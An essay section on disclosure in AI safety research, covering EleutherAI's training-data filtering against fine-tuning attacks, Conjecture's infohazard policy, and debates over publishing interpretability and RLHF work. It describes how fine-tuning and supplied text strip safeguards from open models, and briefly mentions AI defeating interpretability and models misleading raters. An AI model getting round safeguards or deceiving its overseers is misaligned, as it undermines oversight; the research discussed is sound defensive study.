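By 2025 EleutherAI was working on a way to make open models less dangerous. Companies that keep their weights private can monitor how people use a model and block harmful requests. Once the weights are public, users can remove such protections by training the model further on text of their choice, a process called fine-tuning. Existing methods for preventing this usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never been trained on dangerous material. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

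They chose biological weapons as their example and used relatively harmless knowledge about viruses and laboratory methods as a stand-in for dangerous information. Their filter first searched every training document for suspicious terms. In the full version, any document with at least two such terms went to a small language model, which judged whether it was really about the unwanted topics. More than 90% of documents passed the first check and skipped the second, which used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

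The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as one of the Pythia models. It trained one on unfiltered text. For another, it used a strict filter to remove every document with two suspicious terms, which cut about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the more specialized text used at the end. For a third, it filtered the main text the same way, but in the final stage it used the small language model to keep harmless documents that the filter had flagged, so only about 5% of that text was removed.

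It was hard to measure what the models knew. A person who always picks the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test of such knowledge scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

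To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the forbidden topics. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best protections added after training could withstand. They also withstood fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

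O'Brien and colleagues were frank about how an attacker could still succeed:

- A filtered model can use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.
- Ten thousand steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can do that much can probably do more. The researchers thought good training text would be harder to obtain than chips, since the harmless stand-in collection and its tests had cost over $200,000 to make.
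- Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. Other studies had removed toxic text from training data without reliably making models harder to turn toxic.
- The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests consisted of multiple-choice questions. Success on them is limited evidence about a capable model helping someone in a laboratory.

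The team also tried teaching models false information about the forbidden topics. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them what biology questions look like. Publishing this negative result may save other groups from repeating the experiment.

EleutherAI released the code and the models, including the unfiltered one for comparison. Out of caution, the team withheld its "dataset of filtered pretraining data", presumably the documents that the filters had removed. This was consistent with its findings, because if good text is what an attacker lacks, a ready-made collection of it could be more dangerous than the weights.

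Filtering training data gives developers an option between releasing a model with everything it has learned and keeping it private. They must decide before training which knowledge the public version should lack, because removing it afterwards works much less well. Filtering also protects people only if other developers do the same, since an attacker can choose an unfiltered model with similar abilities.

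Filtering makes openness safer against certain kinds of misuse, but it does much less to address MIRI's fear that published research would speed up capabilities. A model without knowledge of viruses is just as useful for studying how to train better models, so an organization with that fear faces nearly the same choice about openness as before.

### EleutherAI's policy in 2026

EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff. It still works mainly on its public Discord server, though it asks people who only want to learn about AI research to mostly observe. It still releases training data, software and models, and says that the ability to study these systems should not be limited to a handful of companies. One of its main lines of research is now safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and it runs a programme on filtering and similar methods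 with FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit.

EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open model. According to its history, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen to a three-way tie for sixth-largest open model by the end of 2022, and other developers had released models as large as GPT-3. Researchers no longer needed EleutherAI to provide access to large models, so its staff could work on the questions for which they had originally wanted that access. EleutherAI describes its technology as "highly promising and potentially dangerous", but in its public account of its work it sets no level of ability above which it would keep a model private. The closest it has come to setting one is its 2021 promise about a model of unprecedented size.

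## Conjecture's three levels of disclosure

In March 2022, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of EleutherAI's founders, started Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a company that developed software for a cryptocurrency. Leahy had helped run EleutherAI as one of the most open research groups in AI, but Conjecture would keep its research and models private unless its staff decided to release them.

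### Why the founders chose a closed default

LessWrong readers asked Leahy why he was now doing the opposite of what EleutherAI did. He thought that EleutherAI's members had been remarkably good at not publicizing every discovery, but that a public server limited how well they could contain a dangerous idea.

Nobody can recall information once it has spread. A group that shares by default therefore makes an irreversible choice each time someone posts a result, often without noticing, and may later have to try to limit the damage. Leahy wanted sharing to be deliberate. With a closed default, researchers would have to think about a result's long-term effects before anyone outside saw it, and they could still publish it afterwards.

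He also thought it almost certain that alignment work on existing kinds of AI would turn up ways to make AI more capable. A method that stops a model from misinterpreting its instructions also makes the model more useful.

Leahy still defended EleutherAI's releases, on the grounds that the main danger of large language models came from the knowledge that they were possible. The same reasoning can also support his new policy. EleutherAI had mostly rebuilt models that companies had already described, whereas Conjecture hoped to have new ideas, and disclosing those could do more harm.

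### What counted as an infohazard

Conjecture (2022) published its policy on 29 July, after comments from outside researchers, including Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. It wanted outsiders to be able to shame it if it broke its rules. It also hoped that other groups would adopt similar rules, since two organizations can talk more freely when each knows what the other will keep secret. Conjecture admitted that this trust would rest mostly on reputation, because people in such a small field would remember who had leaked a secret they had agreed to keep.

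The policy applied to employees, interns and collaborators, and covered only information that directly helps to build AGI. Conjecture excluded anything that might merely embarrass it. This limit was valuable because, as Partnership on AI had pointed out, companies can cite responsibility as an excuse to protect their own interests. The rules dealt mainly with accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to later policies.

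Staff had to presume that five kinds of information were infohazards:

1. code that trains neural networks faster
2. a new technique that does so
3. a new theory that leads to such techniques
4. the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

Conjecture's disclosure policy covers its use of published techniques, and even its interest in them, because revealing either draws attention to harmful ideas. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. Researchers propose many ways to speed up training, and knowing which ones a competent team thought worth trying would help a company short of time.

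This part of the list is awkward for safety research because interpretability papers normally describe how researchers trained the models they studied, so that others can repeat the work. At Conjecture, that description could be an infohazard. The list is also limited to faster training, although a way to get better reasoning out of a finished model might help capabilities researchers just as much. For such cases, staff had only a general instruction to start a project as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities.

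### Secret, private and public

Conjecture gave every project one of three disclosure levels. Staff could share a secret project only with people named on a written list. They could share a private project with whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at Redwood Research, another alignment organization. They could tell anyone about a public project, and Conjecture counted anything on LessWrong or EleutherAI's open chat channels as public. The groups for private projects could be loosely defined, because Conjecture had no time to formally track every conversation. But it told staff to use the private level sparingly, since the public and secret levels were clearer.

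Where possible, Conjecture applied a level to a whole project or collection of code, since people find it easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. It accepted that this would make some harmless findings secret along with the dangerous ones. Each secret or private project had an access document that recorded who knew about it. Members of a secret project could also use the document to whitelist particular facts, by agreeing in writing to share them more widely. Whitelisted facts only became private, so members still could not post them online.

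Conjecture's "appointed infohazard coordinator" had access to every secret and private project. Leahy, the chief executive, held this role, with Alfour and then Black next in line. The coordinator had to agree to anyone's request to make a new project secret unless he could show that the matter was too complicated to accept immediately. Loosening a restriction took much more agreement than imposing one.

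| Step | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Start a project as secret | The coordinator, who accepts by default |
| Add a person to a secret project | Existing members, who can each object; the coordinator settles disputes and has a veto |
| Move a project from secret to private | Every member and the coordinator |
| Move a project from private to public | Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
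| Make a private or public project secret | The coordinator and usually the project lead, once the person proposing it has made the case |

Conjecture advised against trying to withdraw public information, because the attempt can attract more attention than the information did. If a private project became secret, its members were supposed to contact everyone who already knew about it, where feasible, and add them to the list.

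### From a training speed-up to a proposed paper

A hypothetical project shows how these rules would work together. Ana, an interpretability researcher, is running a public project on how the parts of a small language model develop during training. She notices that some layers stop changing early, and that freezing them then cuts training time by a fifth without making the model worse.

Ana must treat the discovery as an infohazard until someone checks it. She tells her project lead, Ben, in person, since Conjecture asked staff to avoid putting secrets in writing where possible. Ben and Leahy discuss what the finding covers, whether anyone has written it down, who knows about it and who needs to know. The original project stays public, but they set up a separate secret project with three names on its access list and move Ana's code and notes to a folder that only those three can open.

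They soon need an engineer to test the method on a larger model. Any of them can propose Chen, and the others can then object. Leahy can veto Chen even if nobody objects, though he is supposed to do so only when he knows something the others don't.

At a conference, Ana meets a researcher who has had a similar idea and is leaving the next day. Conjecture's rules make no exception for conversations that may not be possible later, and Conjecture called the resulting delay "a feature and not a bug". Ana can find out how far along the other researcher is, but she can't discuss her own work.

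Some months later, she wants to write a paper that describes the layers that settle early but leaves out the speed-up. The observation would interest other interpretability researchers, but it is secret too because it is closely related to the secret project. The four members can whitelist it, but that only lets them tell particular groups. To publish, they must all agree to move the work to the private level, all agree again to make it public, and then get approval from a strong majority of the trusted outsiders. If Chen thinks an alert reader could infer the speed-up from the paper, he can block it by himself.

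Suppose a company publishes the same speed-up while they are still arguing. Ana's technique is no longer new, but her paper might have to stay private because it would reveal that Conjecture had used the technique. In the rediscovery model, publishing the paper now can do little further harm, apart from drawing attention to the technique. Under Conjecture's list, a result could therefore stay hidden after most of the reason for hiding it had gone.

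### Contracts, honesty and strain

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that restated the policy. It would dismiss anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including senior leaders. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, in front of the people who already knew the secret. If he was the suspect, Alfour would decide. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, particularly in the first few months, and urged staff to report them quickly. The leniency was sensible, because people who expect to be dismissed for a mistake may hide it until it is too late to contain the leak.

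Staff who were asked directly about secrets were supposed to say that they were following a policy of hiding some things, and to explain why. They could also say that they were working on something secret, but not what it was. Jessica Taylor had suggested almost the same rule for MIRI.

Conjecture's practical advice was more guarded. The company thought staff would usually find it easier and safer to talk about other work and avoid implying that infohazards existed. Ideally, nobody would know how many secret projects there were unless they needed to. An employee could follow this advice without lying by never volunteering that a secret existed and never denying it, but an outsider would have to know what to ask to find out about it.

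Staff had to keep secrets from their romantic partners too. Conjecture pointed out that a person who confides in a partner makes everyone else on the project depend on that partner's discretion.

The company expected this secrecy to be hard on people. Its staff were mostly young immigrants who did much of their socializing with colleagues, and talking about work was a large part of it. Conjecture thought it should generally avoid employing people who had difficulty keeping secrets, but knew it could not reliably identify them in advance. Since stressed or isolated employees are more likely to leak, it considered giving everyone some work they could discuss and letting a trusted friend know the general outline of a secret project, but it guaranteed neither.

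### The chance that thirty people keep a secret

Conjecture used a short calculation to explain why it did not trust all its employees with everything. If each person independently has probability *q* of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all *n* people do so is *q*^*n*. The three figures Conjecture gave for a company of 30 are correct. The chance is much higher for a team of five, so a short access list helps considerably.

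| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture gave no evidence about how often people leak, and the assumption that they leak independently is doubtful because colleagues share training, habits and software. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, where each person has a 99% chance of keeping its secrets, or a careless one, where the chance is 91%. The average is 95%, but the chance that all 30 people keep the secrets is about 40% instead of 21%. Ignoring shared habits therefore makes the original calculation too pessimistic, although in a careless company several people may leak at once.

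The formula also leaves out time, although Conjecture recognized that a secret is harder to keep for ten years than for a month. If five people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret in any given month, together they have a 55% chance of keeping it for a year and about a 0.2% chance of keeping it for ten. At these odds, even limiting a secret to five people can only delay a leak. Conjecture thought AGI was not many years away, so a delay might have been enough.

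Dividing employees into small teams limits what each of them can give away, though it doesn't reduce the number who slip up. Suppose a company has 30 employees and six secrets, each employee has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, and anyone who slips reveals everything they know. If everybody knows all six secrets, the company should expect to lose about 4.7 of them. If each secret belongs to a separate team of five, it should expect to lose about 1.4. This benefit shrinks if one person belongs to every team, as Leahy did.

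### Criticisms of the policy

One LessWrong reader wanted help deciding whether to treat a particular idea as an infohazard, and why, but found mostly procedure. Beyond the list of five, project leads and Leahy had to use their own judgment, unless Conjecture had more detailed criteria that it kept secret. Conjecture had noticed the gap itself and promised better guidelines after a few months' trial. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a tidier and apparently later version, includes neither the promise nor the better guidelines.

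A disclosure procedure can be useful without precise criteria because it makes people consider whether to share their work, but Conjecture's focused mainly on the danger of sharing. When Leahy and a project lead chose a disclosure level, they had to consider who knew about the work and who should. The policy did not require them to estimate how much the work would help safety researchers elsewhere, or to ask how soon others would find the result, which largely determines what secrecy can achieve.

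The approvals could also be slow. When Conjecture posted the policy on LessWrong, a reader from Lightcone, which runs the site, objected to making decisions by consensus and preferred to have one person decide, or to let a certain number of members block a decision. Lightcone had learned to assume that outside parties would always be too slow, so the reader suggested that reviewers promise to vote within a month. The reader also suggested that the coordinator answer simple questions about sharing on the same day, because otherwise a team might put off a useful conversation for months while he was busy.

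Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a harmless release, a team of five will agree unanimously 59% of the time, but a team of 15 only 21% of the time. The leak formula works the same way, so the biggest secret projects are both the most likely to leak and the hardest to make public. Requiring unanimity protects against the unilateralist's curse within a team, since no overconfident member can release a result alone, but it also lets the most nervous member block a release.

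Other critics were more worried about Leahy's power. The Lightcone reader thought he would struggle to make strategic decisions if nobody else knew enough to discuss them, and suggested that a second person should know every secret. In 2023, two anonymous critics added that employees who could not see much of Conjecture's work would find it hard to criticize its strategy, or even to tell whether it was making AI more dangerous. They were unsure how serious this was, since they did not know how much Conjecture kept from its own staff. The design was risky in any case, because a chief executive is likely to have more prestige invested in a company's plans than anyone else, and at Conjecture only he had a right to see all the work that might show those plans were failing.

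Outside reviewers could have provided a check, but Conjecture had not yet appointed any when it published the policy. It was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and the independent researcher John Wentworth, and asked readers to suggest others. The tidier version leaves out these names. It still mentions a list of "Trusted Sources" whom Conjecture might consult if Leahy came under suspicion, but no longer includes the list.

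Leahy and a project lead could make a new project public from the start without the outside reviewers' approval. The reviewers had a say only over work that had begun as secret or private, which was presumably the most dangerous.

The anonymous critics also doubted that the policy would last. The founders controlled most of the voting shares and could abandon it, perhaps under commercial pressure, and Leahy had already changed his mind more than once about releasing models. A reader replied that it was unfair to hold this against him, because people should be free to change their views. That is right, but it doesn't answer the critics' practical point. Employees who signed the nondisclosure agreements could be legally liable for breaking the rules, while the company risked only its reputation by rewriting them.

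Conjecture's replies dealt with little of this. In the policy itself, Conjecture defended the coordinator's role on the grounds that whoever ran the company needed to know what it was working on and what it was deliberately leaving alone. Leahy would also be staking his own reputation whenever he judged a leak. When the anonymous critics published their article, Conjecture's leaders called it a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said they had discussed their strategy with about 15 grant recommenders, and that this was a deeper audit than almost any other alignment organization had undergone. The critics answered that over 90% of their article came from public information and their own impressions.

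The discussions with grantmakers show that Conjecture was willing to explain itself to some outsiders. But they took place in August 2022, soon after the policy began, and the leaders' reply did not address the concern that employees could not see one another's work. Conjecture also offered to debate its critics in public and suggested that every AI organization answer a questionnaire about its plans.

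### How Conjecture used the policy

By November 2022, Conjecture had made the policy binding on all employees and had also published a good deal of research (Conjecture, 2022). One paper proposed that geometric regions called polytopes, rather than individual neurons, might be the basic units for understanding a neural network. A popular essay, "Simulators", described models like GPT-3 as systems that can imitate many different characters. Another post discussed how a capable AI might defeat interpretability methods.

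Conjecture said that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment and that the practical value of the polytope research was so far "negligible". It blamed this on researchers spending too long polishing their work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassing themselves, rather than on secrecy. Conjecture decided to publish faster, even if some of the work was "stupid", while still withholding infohazards. It also thought that other groups had many unpublished small experiments that they ought to share.

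The policy may have made this easier, since researchers have less reason to hesitate over harmless projects once a company has separated out the dangerous ones. But Conjecture did not report how many projects it had at each level, how often staff had accidentally leaked something, or whether it had changed any rules after its quarterly reviews. A reader had asked for a progress report after six months, while noting that Conjecture might struggle to write one without leaking information. Publishing the number of secret projects would have gone against Conjecture's wish that few people know it. Publishing the number of accidental leaks or blocked requests to publish would have revealed much less.

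The policy affected outsiders more clearly when Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation, a new programme to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in humanlike ways. Conjecture published an outline in February 2023 but withheld details because of the policy. Readers asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind it. According to the anonymous critics, those readers had received no answers by June.

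The critics suggested that Conjecture publish more of the plan or, if it could identify a specific danger, show the plan to a few trusted researchers. Conjecture's existing rules already allowed the second option, since the access list for a secret project could include outsiders. Conjecture may have done this without announcing it, but neither published version of the policy names a reviewer who had accepted the role, and Conjecture's review of its first eight months does not mention any.

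Other organizations praised the policy more readily than they copied it. Ben Pace, who had commented on MIRI's policy four years earlier, called Conjecture's "pretty thoughtful" in a reply to *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), the Alignment Forum version of the same review, though he disagreed with some of the organization's work. Conjecture said that no other organization had publicly committed to a similar policy by then, and that it knew of only one that had adopted one privately. Orthogonal, a small group working on the mathematical foundations of alignment, linked to the policy when it announced its launch in April 2023, but this is weak evidence that it followed the same rules. Anthropic, one of the large AI companies, said that it weighed the benefits and risks of each release and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases, but it published less of its procedure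 than Conjecture did.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August, but it contains no instructions for handling secrets if the company closes. Every member of a private project must agree before it can become public, but many researchers had left years earlier, including the pair who wrote "Simulators" and much of the interpretability team. Conjecture never specified whether former members keep their vote. If it has unpublished results that are now harmless, they may stay hidden because nobody is left to organize their release.

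## The dispute over publishing interpretability and other applied alignment research

Conjecture did much of its early research in mechanistic interpretability. By 2023 this field had become a test case for disclosure policies, because a researcher who understands how a network works may also see how to improve it. MIRI's older theories had little practical connection to the systems companies were building, but interpretability researchers study those systems, or smaller versions of them, so a company might be able to use their findings immediately.

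One LessWrong reader thought that neural network theory was "all one tech tree". The reader doubted that insights into neural networks would divide into those for controlling AI and those for strengthening it, just as quantum mechanics does not divide into a part for building reactors and a part for building bombs.

### Three routes from understanding to capabilities

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out the arguments and collected several colleagues' opinions. They began with the case for publishing. Alignment is probably too hard for a few groups working separately, and newcomers cannot build on documents that circulate in private. People take more care over work that strangers will read. Interpretability is also concrete enough for ordinary academic conferences, where it may attract researchers who have never thought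 about alignment.

Against this, they described three ways in which a finding could make AI more capable:

- A change that makes a network easier to understand might also make it more efficient. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened.
- Someone else might read the finding and think of a better network. They knew of two capabilities papers with this history, and the researchers responsible had confirmed it.
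- Developers might use interpretability tools to speed up their own experiments, for example by checking whether a model has learned a particular concept.

Interpretability had produced few capability gains by then, but Hobbhahn and Chan suspected this was only because the field was too primitive to be much use to anyone. A contributor who signed as Lucius agreed. He thought alignment would require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2. Developers had found existing designs mostly by guesswork, so he expected anyone with that much understanding to be able to improve on them enormously.

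Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to account for most of the good and most of the harm, so a group that has safely published five minor results cannot conclude that a major one will be safe. If 2% of interpretability papers did serious harm, a group would still have a 67% chance of publishing 20 papers without a seriously harmful one, so even 20 safe papers would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

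They recommended choosing the audience to suit the result. From smallest to largest, the audiences are a few trusted colleagues who receive a private document, readers of alignment forums, readers of public preprints, and the audience of a major conference. A fundamental insight should go to trusted colleagues first because it might change how developers design or train networks. Methods for detecting what a model represents seemed less risky, and another example of a familiar mechanism carried very little risk. Unlike Conjecture's procedure, this approach requires researchers to compare the expected benefit to alignment with the expected harm. But to do this, they have to recognize which insights are fundamental and guess how strangers will use them.

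### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

The best-documented case of spillover began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with the words before it. An induction head is a part of this mechanism that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head predicts "Lovelace". The paper suggested that these heads might account for most of a large model's ability to learn from the text it is given. It gave strong causal evidence for small models with only attention layers, but only correlational evidence for larger, more typical ones. It presented this kind of reverse engineering as a possible way to address safety problems.

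Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. State space models, which read a text in order and carry forward a running summary, take less, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two toy tasks related to induction heads. In the first, a model is given a string of symbols in which a special marker appears twice, and must repeat the symbol that followed the marker the first time. In the second, called associative recall, it must remember pairs. For example, after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

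Existing state space models did badly at both. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event, or compare symbols at different points in a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do these two things. One part of H3 stores recent symbols, and another can keep a symbol for the rest of the text. The layer can check for a match by multiplying the outputs of these parts with other signals from the input.

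| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not given |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. H3 nearly matched the transformer, which suggests that the two toy tasks captured something important about language. The induction-heads paper clearly helped, since Fu and colleagues cite its claim that abilities like those the tasks test explain most in-context learning.

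But interpretability deserves less credit for H3's most striking result. With two attention layers added, H3 beat the transformer by 1.0 point, but the older Gated State Spaces design beat it by 0.8 with the same addition, so most of the advantage came from mixing the two kinds of layer. Fu and colleagues also took the associative recall task from a different source, and might have noticed a weakness in the older models without any work on induction heads. However, the weakness would have been much less obvious, because those models scored 78% and 86% on associative recall, compared with 7% and 36% on the induction head task. H3 also benefited from other groups' openness, since its developers trained their larger models on EleutherAI's Pile, using training settings from GPT-3.

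In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on H3, aimed to remove attention altogether. They decided which properties of attention to preserve by using tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which they made harder by, for example, enlarging the vocabulary. Their design, Hyena, matched a transformer with 335 million parameters while using 20% less computation in training. It ran 100 times faster than highly optimized attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens.

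In a blog post about Hyena, Poli and colleagues wrote that they had found their breakthrough by "scaling down the problem". Nobody could easily tell early on whether a replacement for attention was any good. The toy tasks took a few minutes at most on common hardware, and results on them partly predicted how well a design would do on real text. Interpretability had therefore helped them reject bad designs quickly, which may have been more useful than any single idea for a good one.

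The blog post also credits a paper by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, as one of several that inspired the project. This was presumably his study of grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. Nanda had contributed an opinion to Hobbhahn and Chan's post saying he would be "pretty surprised" if his grokking work turned out to be directly useful for capabilities. He could hardly have predicted whom the paper would inspire, but he may still have been right, since a paper can inspire a project without being directly useful to it.

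A later LessWrong post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. Chan replied that H3 was one reason he and Hobbhahn had written their post, but that as far as he knew, no capability gain inspired by interpretability had lasted as models grew. Researchers often build a clever structure into a network, and then a simpler design with more computing power overtakes it. He named a few exceptions, such as the skip connections that let information bypass layers. Because such successes are rare and can be very large, he thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

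The H3 and Hyena papers did not show at the time that their designs would help a company at the frontier. The largest H3 models had 2.7 billion parameters, and Poli and colleagues tested Hyena language models with fewer than a billion. But both papers show that safety-motivated research can reach capabilities researchers within months and guide what they build.

### Soares's warning about success

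Soares took an intermediate position in 2023. He still supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay open indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thought closing it would hinder the growth it needed. But if interpretability researchers ever learned enough to make a real difference to alignment, he expected them to find serious capability improvements first, and they would have to start working in private before that happened. He thought it much more important for people doing direct capabilities research to keep their work private.

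In his contribution to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Soares said that if he could coordinate everyone, he would have a large interpretability community share its findings freely among members, keep them from the rest of the world, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

Such a community would struggle to be both large and closed. By Conjecture's formula for leaks, a community of 200 would have only about a 13% chance of keeping its secrets even if each member were 99% reliable. The community would also need to know when to close. Soares gave no test for this, just as he had set no date in 2018 for reviewing MIRI's policy. If understanding improves through many small papers, each may seem too minor to justify withholding the next. Lucius wanted alignment groups to start vetting one another and agreeing on confidentiality early, even if only by giving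 their word, because they would have less time to do so once they had something to hide.

Secrecy does more harm if interpretability depends on tools than if it depends on a single insight, because a closed community could still make scientific discoveries but would have far fewer people to find faults in its software. A reader commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post quoted a writer who compared interpretability tools to early cars and to open software for training networks, which became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and made small repairs. The writer would accept capabilities being six months ahead of schedule after five years if everyone had good tools for looking inside their models and used them.

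### Whether RLHF research sped up AI

Critics of alignment research had a much more consequential example in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work on the method between 2017 and 2020, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

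In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which he had a leading role. He wanted to develop more ambitious methods, in which AI systems would help people judge outputs that were too difficult to judge alone. These methods also required models to learn from expensive human judgments, which most researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical. By building the basic version first, researchers could show that it was practical and then study how it failed, for example when a model misled the people rating it.

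He thought RLHF had done little to speed up capabilities, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered commercially. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it less useful, because people would underestimate what it could do and progress would be more abrupt when they found out. In what he called a wild guess, he estimated that his work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

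One critic on LessWrong strongly disagreed, arguing that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, at least half of it because of RLHF. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. He thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

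Their positions were closer than they first seemed. The critic assumed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so another $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most investment did. If RLHF deserves half the credit, the critic's estimate for its effect is four to eight weeks. Both relied on intuitions about a world without ChatGPT because neither had a way to measure these effects.

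Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, is weak evidence of how well a careful company could have done without RLHF. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But another commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, which better models trained without RLHF did not do, and concluded that Microsoft had trained it poorly.

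In the rediscovery model, Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway weakens both the case for the research and the case against it. He acknowledged that the more ambitious methods did not work well on models the size of GPT-3 because they needed models about 100 times larger than he had estimated. Researchers could perhaps have left RLHF for others to develop later and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale.

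Nondisclosure would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI developed RLHF and also built ChatGPT. According to the critic, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company to set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and many of the same people worked there. If so, a few people changing jobs spread the method more effectively than several years of published papers. Nanda and Stephen Casper, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, both thought that researchers should usually avoid projects that would be too dangerous to publish, advice that is more relevant to RLHF than any rule about publishing papers.

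### Withholding a partial solution

Some critics also worried that RLHF hides problems without solving them, because it discourages outputs that look bad to human raters but can miss bad outputs that look fine. A company may delay releasing a model with obvious faults, then release it once those are removed, even though deeper ones remain. On this argument, an alignment organization with a partial solution should sometimes keep it private until it has the rest, even if the technique does not improve capabilities.

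Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if a company deploys it, and that an incomplete safety technique would reduce this to 15%. Without the technique, the company has a 50% chance of deploying the model, so the overall risk is 10%. If the technique makes the company more confident and the chance of deployment rises to 80%, the overall risk rises to 12%, although the model is safer. Publishing the technique does more harm than good if the chance of deployment rises above about 67%.

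Christiano thought the false-security argument relied on an unreasonably optimistic view of how companies respond to superficial problems. Without RLHF, they would try a long series of cruder fixes, and they could always adopt RLHF later. In the example, if the company has an 80% chance of deploying the model whatever alignment researchers do, publishing reduces the risk from 16% to 12%. The argument for withholding is therefore strongest when a company is undecided and has no other fix available, and weak when competition has already led it to decide to deploy.

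An organization can also reduce false confidence in a technique by publishing its failures along with its successes, as O'Brien and colleagues did for EleutherAI's filtered models. Companies may ignore the warnings, but if the organization keeps the technique private, a company that invents it independently will have to discover the flaws without any warning.

### Leake's case for near-total secrecy

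Tamsin Leake, the founder of Orthogonal, went much further than Soares. In 2024 she argued that alignment researchers should share almost all ideas about AI only with other researchers they trust, and should use LessWrong mainly to teach people to reason better and to persuade capabilities researchers to stop.

She started from the view that alignment has to be solved before anyone builds superintelligence, so it isn't enough for a publication to help alignment if it helps capabilities more. She believed that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building any superintelligence, and that many more people, with far more money, are attempting the easier task. She also suspected that people who take alignment seriously tend to reason better, and so already have more of the ideas they need. If so, a new idea helps them less than it helps people who don't take alignment seriously.

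Leake argued that mentioning an idea again can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even if the idea is already public. If a ship has 85% sailed, she wrote, it is better not to bring that up to 87%. She did not think a harm was acceptable just because it was small. She admitted that researchers had no good system for sharing work privately, and advised them to keep their work to themselves in the meantime.

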